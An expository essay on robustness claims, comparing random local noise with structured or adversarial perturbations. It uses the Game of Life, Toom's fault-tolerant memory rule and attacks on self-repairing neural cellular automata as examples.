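# Random local noise and structured deployment shift as models of perturbation for AI agents

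## What a robustness claim says and what it leaves open

Robustness is a system's capacity to keep working, or to recover, when something disturbs it. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulated worlds, usually test it with random local noise. They flip cells or add small errors to single parts, drawing each error independently of the others and of the system's state. People who deploy neural networks must also handle structured perturbations, which are correlated across a system's parts, across time or across copies of the system, or are selected by someone for their effect. For example, evening light changes every pixel of a camera image at once, and a hostile user can try a thousand inputs and keep the one that works. A system may withstand random noise and still fail under a structured perturbation. Whether that failure refutes an earlier claim of robustness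 depends on exactly what was claimed.

### A grid world and a trained function

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update in steps, all following the same rule based on the states of their neighbours. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Only the starting position can be random, because the rule determines every later step.

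A few small patterns recur in discussions of robustness in Life. The block is a two-by-two square of live cells. It never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours. The glider is five cells whose shape reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The eater is a static figure of seven cells that can destroy a glider arriving on the right path. It takes only four steps to recover its shape after the collision, according to *Eater 1* on LifeWiki, an encyclopedia kept by Life enthusiasts.

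A neural agent is a trained function from inputs to actions, such as from pixels to a steering command or from text to a line of code. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, which then stay fixed unless somebody trains it further. Tests of such agents mostly disturb the inputs and leave the function alone. This assumes a clear border between agent and world, a picture that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call dualistic in *Embedded Agency*. They contrast it with an embedded agent, which is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings and has no well-defined channels for input and output. A pattern in the Game of Life is embedded in this sense, because both the pattern and whatever hits it consist of cells.

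### The four parts of a claim

The block is a useful test case because one can work out every outcome on paper. The block and the ring of dead cells around it form a four-by-four square, and we consider flipping any one of its sixteen cells. If the flip kills a cell of the block, the gap has exactly three live neighbours and fills again at the next step. If it turns on one of the eight ring cells that share an edge with the block, the two nearest block cells now have four live neighbours and die, and the board is empty within four steps. If it turns on one of the ring's four corners, the block becomes a boat, a different stable figure with five cells.

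The block's measured robustness depends on which flips are tested and what counts as survival. The block recovers from 4 of the 16 flips, a survival rate of 25%. If ending in any stable figure counts as survival, the rate is 50%. If the test only deletes cells, the rate is 100%. If robustness requires every flip in the square to be harmless, the block is not robust.

A robustness claim has four parts: the system, the success criterion, the disturbances, and the rule for combining the results. The disturbances may be given as a set or as a distribution that assigns each one a probability. The rule is usually to average the results, which gives a survival rate, or to take the worst one, which shows whether the system survives every disturbance. A system can fail the worst-case test and still have a very high survival rate. If it passes, its survival rate is 100% under every distribution over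 the same set. But a perfect score on a sample of disturbances does not imply that the system would pass, since the sample may have missed a disturbance that makes it fail.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, divide robustness in machine learning along similar lines. They name a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to consider, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. The target is robust if it moves by no more than the tolerance for every value of the modifier in the domain. This fixes the combining rule at "every", but the target can itself be an average. The target they treat as most important, performance in deployment, normally is an average over cases. An X-ray model could therefore satisfy the formula for every make of scanner while misreading the same small group of patients on all of them.

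### "Every" and "most"

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint's attempt to define agency also centres on a strict "every". He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, despite perturbations along the way. A building crew with its site and materials qualifies, because if someone takes down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it in the morning. A satellite does not qualify, because after a nudge it follows a new orbit. Flint measures robustness by the number of dimensions along which the system can be disturbed and the size of the disturbance it can absorb. He does not specify how to sample the disturbances.

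Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, define robustness precisely for Life. Their agent is a finite pattern p. A context c is a board with a hole into which p fits, and c(p) is the resulting board. A property P is a set of boards. The pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if and only if, for every c in C, the run starting from c(p) eventually reaches a board in P. For example, the eater is robust if the boards in C contain only gliders approaching it along a path it can handle, and P contains only the board that is empty apart from the eater. In Flint's terms, they count the eater as an optimizing system, like a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. They do not count the block, which stays put until something hits it, or the glider, which never recovers its old course if a collision redirects it.

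Under this definition, the strength of a robustness claim depends on C and P. A larger C means more variation to withstand, and a smaller P means a more demanding goal. Krakovna and Kumar left open how to measure either size. The choice matters because any pattern is robust for a property broad enough to include every board. They encountered a version of this problem when they first listed the empty board as an optimizing system, since a few stray cells on it die out, and then noticed that by the same reasoning every finite pattern would be one.

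One bad context in C is enough to disprove a claim in this form. Experiments mostly report survival rates instead, because nobody can test every disturbance. Flint had to choose between these two standards in a thought experiment about the Game of Life, where a pattern in a small region must shape the whole board, whatever random cells fill the rest. Requiring success for every filling is hopeless, since some fillings contain a rival pattern that pushes the board toward a conflicting outcome. He proposed requiring success in at least 99% of fillings, because most random ones are not adversarial. That standard is sensible for random surroundings, but it does not guarantee success when somebody has arranged the surroundings.

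Requiring a neural network to give the same label to every realistic image within a fixed distance can be too strong. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) proves this with a classifier of handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever the classifier labels an image "2", it gives the same label to every realistic image within a fixed distance ε. Suppose also that any realistic image can be gradually changed into any other while remaining realistic. Then a chain of realistic images, each less than ε from the next, connects any image labeled "2" to any other realistic image. Each image in the chain must get the same label as the one before it, so the classifier labels either every realistic image "2" or none of them.

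Hornischer considers two ways to avoid this problem. The first lets ε depend on the input and shrink near the border between classes. But then any ordinary continuous network with a simple cut-off counts as robust, however badly trained, because ε may be uselessly small. The second requires the same behaviour on most nearby inputs instead of all of them, where inputs are weighted by closeness and "most" means more than some threshold, such as 70%. This is effectively a survival rate, and the input one cares about may be among the exceptions.

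The proof rules out one fixed margin around all inputs, including those on a border between classes, but worst-case tests are still useful. A tester can fix ε, search for the worst disturbance of each test input, and report the share of inputs that withstand it. Studies of worst-case noise in images commonly do this, finding the worst case for each image and then averaging over images.

### Disturbances that start inside the world

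A tester who flips a cell changes the Life board from outside. Krakovna and Kumar's contexts can instead contain a glider some distance away that will strike the pattern after a certain number of steps. They call this an embedded perturbation. The glider obeys the same rule as everything else on the board and arrives with a definite shape and direction at a definite time.

The two kinds of test cover different perturbations. When Krakovna and Kumar place a pattern in a context, they clear a margin one cell wide around it by default. The adjacent flips that destroyed the block in the example above therefore cannot occur at the start of a run, and any disturbance has to travel to the block. Krakovna and Kumar leave interventions in the middle of a run to an alternative definition and suspect that some of these interventions have no embedded counterpart. In artificial-life work, a survival rate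 from random flips and a proof of robustness within a set of contexts may both be correct yet provide no information about each other. Beer's count of the disturbances that a glider survives, for instance, rests on changes made from outside.

Few Life patterns do well under either test. One experienced commenter on *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* writes that almost any change makes a typical pattern disintegrate, and that it is an open problem whether any pattern can recover no matter which single cell is flipped.

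Krakovna and Kumar also suggest that robustness may conflict with retargetability, the ease with which a small change gives a system a new goal. Their example is a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer, built out of Life cells. Changing the input on its tape changes what it computes, so the machine is not robust to contexts that alter the tape. They do not prove a general trade-off, and the example supports a narrower claim. The machine is both robust and retargetable when its surroundings contain only static figures that are clear of it, and the conflict arises when a disturbance can reach the tape. An agent that takes its goal from an input is exposed in the same way if others can write to that input.

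### Ways to depart from random local noise

Actual disturbances often combine several of these features:

- Correlation in space. Nine deleted cells in one spot can remove a structure that nine scattered deletions would leave mostly intact.
- Correlation in time. An eater needs its four steps to recover. The commenter quoted above describes a wall of glider-eating patterns that stops gliders on many adjacent lanes and fails when two come down the same lane too close together.
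- Correlation across copies. Suppose 100 agents each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about one fails on an average day, and all 100 practically never fail together. If they run the same network and meet the same rare situation at once, the average is unchanged, but the failures arrive as 100 on a single day.
- Dependence on the system's state. A wrong sensor reading may be harmless on a quiet afternoon and cause a blackout when the power lines are already near their limits.
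- Selection. A person or a program looks for disturbances that work, with or without knowledge of how the system works inside.
- Repeated attempts. Whoever causes the disturbance gets another go.

If some disturbances are fatal, enough random ones will probably make a system fail, even if nobody selects them skillfully. When a fraction p of disturbances is fatal, the probability that none of n independent random draws is fatal is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that survives 99.9% of disturbances (p = 0.001) therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 draws and about a 95% chance in 3,000.

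The same arithmetic limits what a test with no failures can establish. A system with a fatal fraction of p = 0.003 would survive 1,000 random disturbances about 5% of the time, so surviving them all does not rule out that value of p with much confidence.

A searcher who can follow a signal needs far fewer tries. Suppose a disturbance consists of ten yes-or-no choices and exactly one of the 1,024 combinations is fatal, which again puts p near 0.001. Suppose also that some score, such as the system's reported confidence, drops each time another choice matches the fatal combination. The searcher can start with any combination, change one choice at a time, and keep the changes that lower the score. This finds the fatal combination in at most eleven tries. Without the signal, a searcher who avoids repeats may need all 1,024. The survival rate under random disturbances is 99.9% in both cases, so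 it doesn't show whether such a signal exists.

### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison between random noise and a structured attack changes only the structure of the disturbance. The system, the success criterion and the budget must stay the same. The budget is the limit on how much can be disturbed, such as the number of cells, the size of a change to an image, or the number of attempts. If a system survives mild random noise but breaks under a strong attack, the comparison doesn't show whether the attack's strength or its structure made the difference.

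The glider shows how much a perturbation's structure can matter even when its strength is fixed. Five cells turned on at random in an empty ten-by-ten area have about 75 million possible arrangements. Only 1,024 of these, or about one in 73,500, are gliders, counting every position, direction and phase. A random test with a budget of five cells will therefore almost never send a glider, though an opponent with the same budget can send one every time.

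Matching budgets requires choosing a measure of distance, and Hornischer notes that which measure is right for inputs remains an open problem. For example, adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 pixels and adding 1 to a single pixel are equally large changes in Euclidean distance, but the second is 100 times larger when measured by the largest change to any one pixel.

In an experiment on a simulated power grid, an agent's performance varied widely across disturbances whose budgets did not match. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested an agent that relieves overloaded lines. The tests altered the measurements the agent received but left the grid itself alone. A random disturber corrupted single readings, for half an hour of grid time on average. A gradient-based attacker estimated at every step which small changes would make the agent's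 preferred action look worse. A third disturber had learned by trial and error when and how to alter the measurements. The agent's total reward and its time before a grid failure mostly stayed above 90% of normal under the random and gradient-based disturbances, but both fell below 30% under the learned one.

The attackers and the random disturber were not all allowed the same changes. The gradient-based attacker could shift each reading by at most 10%. The learned attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. The random disturber could set a reading to zero too, and its other errors had no fixed cap. Some of the gap between 90% and 30% may come from the timing and choice of changes and some from their size, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two.

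The gradient-based attack changed only about 1.7 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, even though it was guided by the agent's own preferences. Random faults changed between 6 and 34, depending on how often they occurred, and the learned disturber changed 53. A deliberate attack can therefore have less effect than random noise if it has a tighter budget or is poorly targeted, so surviving one such attack is weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

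## A one-bit memory grid under independent and permanent faults

In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to compute reliably with logic gates that each give a wrong output with some small probability ε, independently of the others. He proved that for any target error probability δ, there is a fault rate ε low enough that every circuit, whatever its size, has a larger counterpart that computes the same thing and errs with probability at most δ. The counterpart carries each signal on a bundle of wires and passes the bundle through small circuits called restoring organs. If the fraction of wires carrying the wrong value is below 5ε, a restoring organ brings it below 2ε.

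McCann (2007), in *Memory in Media with Manufacturing Faults*, objects that this construction needs arbitrarily long wires that are as reliable as short ones. A cellular automaton avoids the problem because each cell reads only nearby cells. If a two-dimensional grid can hold one bit safely, such grids can serve as the cells of a Game of Life laid out in two further dimensions, which can carry out any computation. The basic question is therefore whether a grid of unreliable cells can hold one bit forever, and mathematicians have proved answers for several perturbation models.

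To store a bit, every cell starts at that bit's value. A fault occurs when a cell does not follow its rule. An error is a cell with the wrong value, whatever the cause. One fault can lead to many errors, so the rule has to remove errors faster than they spread.

### How Toom's rule removes errors

An obvious rule is for each cell to take the majority value among itself and its four nearest neighbours. This rule fails to remove a square island of errors, because even a corner cell has two wrong neighbours, which together with the cell itself make three wrong votes out of five. Unbiased random faults, which push cells towards 0 and 1 equally often, slowly wear the island down. But according to Gács's survey *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), a large island grows if the faults favour the wrong value.

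Toom's rule uses three votes: the cell itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Other researchers simulated it in 1969, and the mathematician Andrei Toom proved in 1974 that it withstands noise. Here is a three-by-three island of 1s in a sea of 0s, with north at the top:

```
start    step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4   step 5
1 1 1    1 1 0    1 0 0    0 0 0    0 0 0    0 0 0
1 1 1    1 1 1    1 1 0    1 0 0    0 0 0    0 0 0
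1 1 1    1 1 1    1 1 1    1 1 0    1 0 0    0 0 0
```

At the start, the north-eastern corner cell is 1 but both of its neighbours in the vote are 0, so it changes to 0. The two cells next to it then also have two 0 neighbours in their votes, so they change at step 2. The correction moves south-west one diagonal at a time.

The same thing happens to an island of any shape. Any island fits inside a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the south-west. A cell just west of the triangle has two correct votes, its own and its northern neighbour's, and a cell just south has its own and its eastern neighbour's, so the island cannot spread past those two sides. Every cell on the sloping side has its northern and eastern neighbours outside the triangle, so it becomes correct at the next step. The sloping side moves inward by one cell per step, and the island disappears after a time proportional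 to its width. Gács's survey shows a simulated island still shrinking when 4% of cells suffer a fault at each step and every fault pushes towards the wrong value.

### What Toom proved

Toom's theorem concerns an infinite grid in which each cell has a fault with probability ε at each step, independently of all other cells and steps. An adversary who knows where and when every fault will occur chooses the value of each faulty cell. By the theorem, for every δ above zero there is some ε above zero such that any given cell is wrong with probability at most δ, however long the grid has been running.

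In this model, faults occur at random places, and an adversary chooses their values. Pippenger and McCann (2007), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates*, give two reasons for including the adversary. Purely random faults supply a system with coin flips that might help it, and real faults do not all occur at exactly the same rate. However, foresight does not help the adversary against Toom's rule, because the rule is monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. An extra error can therefore never reduce later errors, so the adversary's best strategy is to set every faulty cell to the wrong value.

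The theorem also holds under a condition weaker than independence: for any k points in space and time, the probability of faults at all k is at most ε^k. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) calls such faults sparse. The condition permits some correlation, but not much. Suppose a power cut hits the same thousand cells at once, with probability one in a million at each step. To satisfy the condition, ε^1000 would have to be at least one in a million, so ε would have to be at least about 0.986. A defect shared by many copies of a deployed system breaks the condition in the same way.

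The proof traces every error back to faults, and *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) gives a simplified version. If a cell is wrong and did not suffer a fault, at least two of the three cells that voted on its value were wrong one step earlier. Each of those wrong cells either suffered a fault or had at least two wrong votes, and the same reasoning repeats until every branch ends at a fault. From this history the proof extracts an explanation tree, which connects the error to the faults behind it.

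A large explanation tree must contain many faults. The triangle shrinks as time moves forward, so the errors responsible for a given error spread out by one unit with each step into the past. A single fault has no width, so a long history must end in many separate faults. Gács shows that a tree with n faults has at most 4(n − 1) edges.

The last step is to count the trees. Each additional fault multiplies the number of possible trees by at most 16 × 24^8, or about 1.8 trillion, where 24 is the largest number of directions in which a tree can continue from any point. The probability that all the faults in a given tree occur is multiplied by ε for each additional fault. If ε is small enough, this probability shrinks faster than the number of trees grows, so the probabilities of all possible trees add up to a small number.

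Gács works this out for a three-dimensional construction that computes as well as stores data. Each plane stores one symbol of a one-dimensional computation. At every step, the cells apply Toom's rule within their planes, then carry out a step of the computation across planes. If the fault rate is below 1/(32 × 24^8), about 3 in 10^13, the probability that a given cell is wrong at any given time is at most 96 times the fault rate.

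That figure is limited by the proof technique, and the measured threshold is far higher. For Toom's two-dimensional rule alone, an early analysis proved that the grid keeps its bit at fault rates up to 3^−21, or about 1 in 10 billion. Hartarsky and Szabó (2022), in *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours*, improved that bound, and Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025), in *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours*, raised it to 1 in 12,000. Simulations in the 2025 paper put the threshold at about 5.3%, more than 600 times higher.

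A finite grid eventually loses its stored bit because enough faults coincide. Gács's bound for finite planes therefore has an extra term that grows with time. That term shrinks as the planes get wider only if the fault rate is below about 2 in 10^37. At a rate just under 3 in 10^13, the theorem covers infinite planes but gives no useful guarantee for finite ones.

### Cells that are faulty forever

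All of this assumes that faults are transient, so a cell that fails at one step follows its rule again at the next unless it has another fault. In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács calls this assumption essential to this kind of model. McCann's thesis drops it. Each cell has a manufacturing fault with probability β, independently of the other cells, and the adversary controls every such cell at all times. In the combined model, each cell also has transient faults with probability α per step.

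The combined model differs from Toom's only in how faults are correlated over time. At any single step, each cell is still faulty with probability α + β − αβ, independently of the others, and the adversary has the same control over values. But permanent faults violate the condition on sparse faults, because the probability that a given cell is faulty at all of k different times is at least β, however large k is.

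Toom's rule then fails at any positive rates α and β. Take a grid that stores 0 and pick any cell. Somewhere to its east is a permanently faulty cell, marked X below, which the adversary holds at 1:

```
0 0 0 0 X    only the permanent fault
0 0 0 1 X    a transient fault hits the cell to its west
0 0 1 1 X    later, a transient fault hits the next cell
```

After the first transient fault, the cell west of X has two wrong votes, its own and its eastern neighbour's, so it stays wrong forever. It then supports an error in the next cell in the same way, and eventually the chain of errors, all supported by a single permanent fault, reaches the cell we started from.

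This can take a long time. Suppose that one cell in 1,000 is permanently faulty and that each cell suffers a transient fault once in 1,000 steps on average. The nearest permanent fault to the east is about 1,000 cells away on average, and each link in the chain takes at most about 1,000 steps to form. The chosen cell is lost within about a million steps on average, and usually sooner, because errors also spread south. But after 1,000 steps, a typical chain is only a few cells long. A short test would show small patches of errors around the faulty cells, and the memory would seem to work.

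McCann proved that every monotone two-state rule on the square grid shares this weakness, so none can keep both a stored 0 and a stored 1 under combined faults. For any such rule, two clusters of permanently faulty cells can sustain a strip of errors between them once transient faults have hit the whole strip at the same step. McCann and Pippenger (2012) call this structure a pier-supported bridge in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at Low Fault Rates*. On an infinite grid, suitable clusters exist on both sides of any given cell, and transient faults eventually hit the whole strip between them at once. But the wait may be extremely long. If the strip has 100 cells and α is 0.001, it is about 10^300 steps. For rules other than Toom's, the theorem therefore rules out permanent memory but leaves open whether the memory would last long enough for any practical purpose.

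McCann solves the problem by adding a third dimension. He stacks infinitely many copies of the grid and has each cell take its three votes from the plane above instead of its own. A stored value now moves down one plane per step, so it meets any permanently faulty cell at most once, as if the fault were transient, and Toom's proof applies again. The drawback is that a solid computer, unlike a flat one, cannot use the third dimension to bring in power and carry away heat.

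Giving each cell more neighbours can also help. McCann and Pippenger studied majority voting on infinite trees, where every cell has the same number of neighbours and there are no loops. With three or four neighbours per cell, the tree withstands transient faults but not transient and permanent faults combined. With five or more, it withstands the combination too. Their proof for combined faults counts each cell at most once, so that one permanently faulty cell is not counted as many independent faults.

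The square grid can also withstand combined faults, although the simple rules fail on it and the known rule that works is extremely complicated. That rule stacks copies of a one-dimensional automaton, far from monotone, that Gács had built to remember under transient faults. Describing the automaton and proving that it works took more than 120 journal pages.

McCann describes two grids, each of which withstands the kind of fault that defeats the other, so permanent and transient faults cannot be ranked on a single scale of severity. In the first grid, every cell copies its own state. If fewer than half the cells are permanently faulty and there are no transient faults, most cells stay correct forever. With transient faults alone, the grid loses the stored bit, because nothing corrects errors. The second grid uses Toom's rule, shifted so that the whole pattern moves one cell south-west at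 each step. It withstands transient faults, but a two-by-two block of permanently faulty cells anywhere to the north-east of a given cell sends out errors that reach that cell and keep it wrong.

### An adversary who chooses the places

In both of McCann's fault models, the faults occur at random places. An adversary who can also choose the places is much more dangerous, even with fewer faults. Such an adversary can always hit whichever cell we plan to read, so the success criterion has to change. A fairer criterion is whether most cells still hold the right value.

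A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with opposite edges joined, runs Toom's rule and stores 0. The adversary sets one complete row and one complete column to 1, which takes 1,999 faults at a single step, and then does nothing more. Both lines persist because every cell in the row has a wrong eastern neighbour and every cell in the column has a wrong northern neighbour. The cell just south-west of the crossing has wrong neighbours to its north and east, so it becomes wrong at the next step. The errors spread diagonal by diagonal, and within 2,000 steps every cell holds a 1.

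The adversary changes 0.2% of the cells once. Random faults at a rate of 4% hit about 40,000 cells at every step, and that rate is still below the simulated threshold for Toom's rule. The probability that these faults hit every cell in a particular row and column at the same step is about 1 in 10^2,794, but an adversary who knows the rule can work out the attack by hand.

The weakness extends beyond Toom's rule. Lake and Ro (2025), in *Squeezing codes*, describe a family of memory rules that remove an island by squeezing it until it vanishes. They proved these rules robust against rare random faults when all cells update together. But for one of these rules, a single strip of wrong cells around the torus is enough to reverse the stored bit.

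In related models of faulty circuits, the adversary sees the input before choosing the faults. For one class of fault-detecting circuits, *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (2026) proves that it is enough to consider faults that add a fixed error to each value, so, as with Toom's rule, the adversary gains nothing from more elaborate choices of value. The limit on where faults may occur still matters, because an adversary who can corrupt any gate will corrupt the one that produces the output.

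### Memory rules found by training

For decades, Toom's rule was almost the only known simple memory of this kind. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) looked for others by training small neural networks to act as the update rule. The network reads a three-by-three block of cells and outputs the next state of the middle one. There are 2^512 possible two-state rules of this form, far too many to search one by one.

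Pajouheshgar and colleagues trained each network on a 64-by-64 grid that started with large patches of errors, because noise would have taken time to create them. At each step, noise replaced each cell's state with probability p, drawn between 0 and 5%. The two cell states are −1 and +1, and the bias of the noise was drawn between −1, where every replacement is a −1, and +1, where every replacement is a +1. After training, they converted each network into an ordinary two-state rule and tested it in simulation.

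Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories. None was a majority vote or treated the two states symmetrically. One learned rule shrinks islands into small moving triangles, and another squeezes them at an oblique angle. Simulations suggest that these rules keep the stored bit, but there is no proof like Toom's.

How much noise a rule withstood depended heavily on the bias. With all cells updating together, the triangle rule tolerated replacement of up to 32% of cells per step under unbiased noise but only 5 to 6% under fully biased noise. Part of that gap arises because half of all unbiased replacements give the right value, so 32% noise puts the wrong value into only 16% of cells. The remaining factor of about three is due to the bias itself.

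One of the learned rules, D, works only when there is noise. Without it, small islands of −1 in a background of +1 never disappear. A moderate amount of noise with a slight bias towards +1 destabilizes the islands, and the rule then preserves its bit. Pippenger and McCann worried that a system might come to depend on its faults in this way. D would have passed a test run only under noisy conditions.

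The search covered noise of many strengths and biases, but the noise always struck cells independently at each step, so the search did not test permanent faults. Of the 37 learned memories, 31 are monotone, and by McCann's theorem none of those can keep both values on an infinite grid once some cells are permanently faulty. Neither the theorem nor the experiments settle whether the other six can. An adversary who chooses which cells to flip can defeat Toom's rule by flipping cells along two loops around the torus, and the same attack defeats the rules that Pajouheshgar and colleagues describe in detail.

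The timing of updates can matter as much as noise. The learned memories were trained with all cells updating at once, but they also kept working when each cell updated at its own random times. Other rules are less robust to changes in timing. One of Lake and Ro's squeezing rules is provably robust when all cells update together, but it becomes disordered even without noise if fewer than about 38% of cells update at each step. Another still works with random timing, but its noise threshold drops from about 15% to about 3%. Chakraborty and Lee later proved that this second rule keeps its bit under random timing if the noise is weak enough.

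Pajouheshgar and colleagues also disturbed the rules. A rule is a table with 512 entries, one for each possible block of nine cells, and every cell uses the same table. They flipped entries at random and checked whether the altered rule could still remove islands of both kinds. For three of the rules they examined, it took about 50 random flips or more before the chance of passing fell below one half. But one well-chosen flip can ruin a memory whose cells all update together. If the entry for nine −1s gives +1 instead of −1, a grid full of −1s turns into a grid full of +1s in one step. A random flip has a 1 in 512 chance of hitting that entry.

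## Self-repairing neural cellular automata under damage and trained attack

The learned memory rules described above hold a single bit. Neural cellular automata, whose update rule is a small trained network, can also hold whole pictures, and some regrow erased parts. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained such rules to grow an image from one cell, and their lizard became the standard example. A year later the same team trained other cells to take over the lizard, so the same rule has been tested under both random damage and deliberate attack.

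### Growing a lizard from one cell

Each cell holds 16 numbers, four of which are its visible red, green, blue and opacity values. The other twelve have no assigned meaning, but during training they come to serve as memory and as signals to neighbouring cells. A cell counts as alive if its own opacity or a neighbour's is above 0.1, and all other cells reset to zero.

At each step, the network receives a cell's 16 numbers and an estimate of how each number changes horizontally and vertically across the three-by-three block around the cell. It outputs 16 increments, which the cell adds to its state. Each cell skips about half of the steps at random, so the rule has to work without synchronized updates. Information travels at most one cell per step.

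Training begins with one live cell on an empty grid. The rule runs for 64 to 96 steps, and the training program compares the visible numbers with the target picture, pixel by pixel. It then works backwards through all the steps to calculate how each weight in the network contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

This procedure does not control what happens after step 96. When the rules ran longer, some patterns exploded, some decayed, and a few stayed almost stable. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore kept a pool of earlier results and began some training runs from those, so that the network also had to preserve a finished lizard. Rules trained this way kept their pattern and often regrew lost parts without being trained to. For a third version, the researchers erased circular areas from some of the pooled lizards before the rule ran. The network now had to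 repair the holes to reduce its error, and regrowth became much stronger, especially in the middle of the body.

Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, measured regrowth in automata that can each draw five different emoji. They let an emoji grow for 149 steps, set a circular region to zero, and checked the picture 300 steps later. Their recovery score is the share of lost image quality regained. It ranged from 59% for the weakest of six designs to 98% for a design whose cells also take input from more distant cells. All six were trained with random circular damage. Automata trained without a pool did not recover, but drifted or collapsed.

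### Blocks, scattered pixels and noise

Random damage can be more or less structured. In *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata*, Milite, Caravagna and Sottoriva (2025) took automata trained without damage and disturbed their finished emoji in several ways. Two of the tests deleted 100 pixels each, one as a ten-by-ten block and the other as scattered pixels. They measured the error remaining after 100 recovery steps and averaged it over 50 disturbances of each kind.

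The block left a larger error than the scattered pixels in all 24 comparisons, which covered four designs and six emoji. For the ordinary neural automaton, the gap ranged from 4% to 75% and was mostly smaller than the variation from one disturbance to the next. Some of the gap may also come from placement, because the centre of the block always lay on the picture. Milite and colleagues mention no such condition for the scattered pixels, and any that fell on empty background did little harm.

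Milite and colleagues conclude that noise spread over the whole image is far worse than a local deletion, but their figures support this only for some designs. On four of the six emoji, noise on 10% of the pixels left the ordinary automaton with a larger error than deleting a ten-by-ten block did. In their own design, where each cell picks at random among six learned rules, noise was worse on only one emoji, but there the error was 0.071 after noise and 0.008 after the deletion. The amounts of damage also differ, because noise changes values while deletion removes them, and the two affect different numbers of pixels. A good score on one kind of random damage is therefore weak evidence about another kind.

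### Cells that agree on a digit

The cells in *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020) identify the handwritten digit they form. Each pixel of the digit is a cell that communicates only with its immediate neighbours. A cell's state includes a score for each of the ten possible digits, and the highest score sets the cell's colour. The task is complete when all the cells show the right colour.

A cell in the middle of a straight stroke has the same surroundings in a 1, a 4 or a 7, so the information that identifies the digit must reach it through other cells. The cells can agree on the wrong digit or remain divided. Greydanus (2020), who co-wrote *Self-classifying MNIST Digits*, compares the process to an election with swing states in a short account of the paper, and gives an example in which the colours for 4 and 2 compete.

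The cells must also be able to change their answer, because a user can redraw the digit during a run. Spitznagel and Keuper tested this with their own version of the automaton by swapping the digit for another after 150 steps. The share of cells with the right answer was 97.0% just before the swap and 96.4% about 300 steps after it.

### Trained attackers among the cells

Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, froze the trained digit rule and replaced a random 10% of each digit's cells with attackers. The attackers ran a second network of the same design, trained from random weights to make every cell report an eight. An attacker could change only its own state, which its neighbours read, so its effect reached more distant cells only through those neighbours.

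Training the attack took as few as 2,000 steps to converge, about a hundredth of what the original rule had needed. The attackers trained at a density of 10%, but 1% was often enough for the attack to work. A digit in this dataset typically covers 100 to 200 pixels, so 1% is one or two cells. The study shows example digits with the mistakes marked but gives no success rate for either density.

The researchers also added the attackers at step 200 and removed them at step 400. Most but not all digits then returned to the right label, so the false answer usually lasted only while the attackers kept sending signals.

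These attackers resemble McCann's permanently faulty cells but are weaker than his adversary, because each one reads only its own neighbourhood and all of them share one network. Randazzo and colleagues also left the search for the best attacker positions to future work. Their result is therefore a lower bound on what an adversary controlling the same number of cells could do.

The lizard was much harder to take over. The first goal was to remove its tail. Each cell outside the tail had a 10% chance of being an attacker, and the tail contained none, so the attackers had to make the original cells there disappear from a distance. Training took many more steps than on the digits. In six runs with different random placements of attackers, the tail sometimes vanished and sometimes only shrank, and in other runs the whole pattern became unstable.

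The second goal was to turn the lizard red. Attackers making up 10% of the cells had no effect on the original cells, and the researchers had to raise the share to 60% before anything worked. At that density the attackers can make most of the picture red by being red themselves, so the researchers hid them at step 500 and found that a handful of the original cells had turned red. This shows that the frozen rule can produce red cells under outside influence, but it is a much weaker result than turning the whole lizard red. The pattern also broke down when it ran for longer than in training, and attackers at 20 to 30% gave unstable results.

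### One matrix for every cell

Randazzo and colleagues then tried a disturbance that was the same everywhere. At every step, they multiplied the 16 numbers in each living cell by a single trained 16-by-16 matrix A and clipped the results to the range from −3 to 3. The cells kept their original network. The matrix was symmetric, so it had only 136 numbers to train.

They chose multiplication because adding a constant at every step would usually push a value towards infinity, whereas multiplying by a factor below one can shrink it towards zero. At a factor of 0.9, less than 1% of a value remains after 50 steps if nothing else changes it. A symmetric matrix applies a separate factor along each of 16 perpendicular directions, and each direction is a combination of the cell's numbers. The matrix suppresses some combinations, amplifies others, and leaves any combination with a factor of one unchanged.

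Training produced matrices for six targets: a lizard without a tail, a red one, a blue one, and others without various limbs or the head. The headless lizard was the least successful, because the white colouring on the back disappeared along with the head. When the researchers stopped applying a matrix at step 500, the normal lizard grew back. They found no matrix whose effect lasted after they stopped applying it.

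The strength of the disturbance is easy to vary. With I as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the researchers used

A_k = kA + (1 − k)I.

At k = 0 the cells are undisturbed, and at k = 1 they receive the full trained matrix. Because A_k − I = k(A − I), k and −k are disturbances of equal size in opposite directions. With the matrix that removes the tail, raising k from 0 to 1 gradually shortened the tail, while negative values lengthened it, so disturbances of the same size can have different effects depending on their direction. As k moved further from zero, the pattern became unstable and eventually grew without limit.

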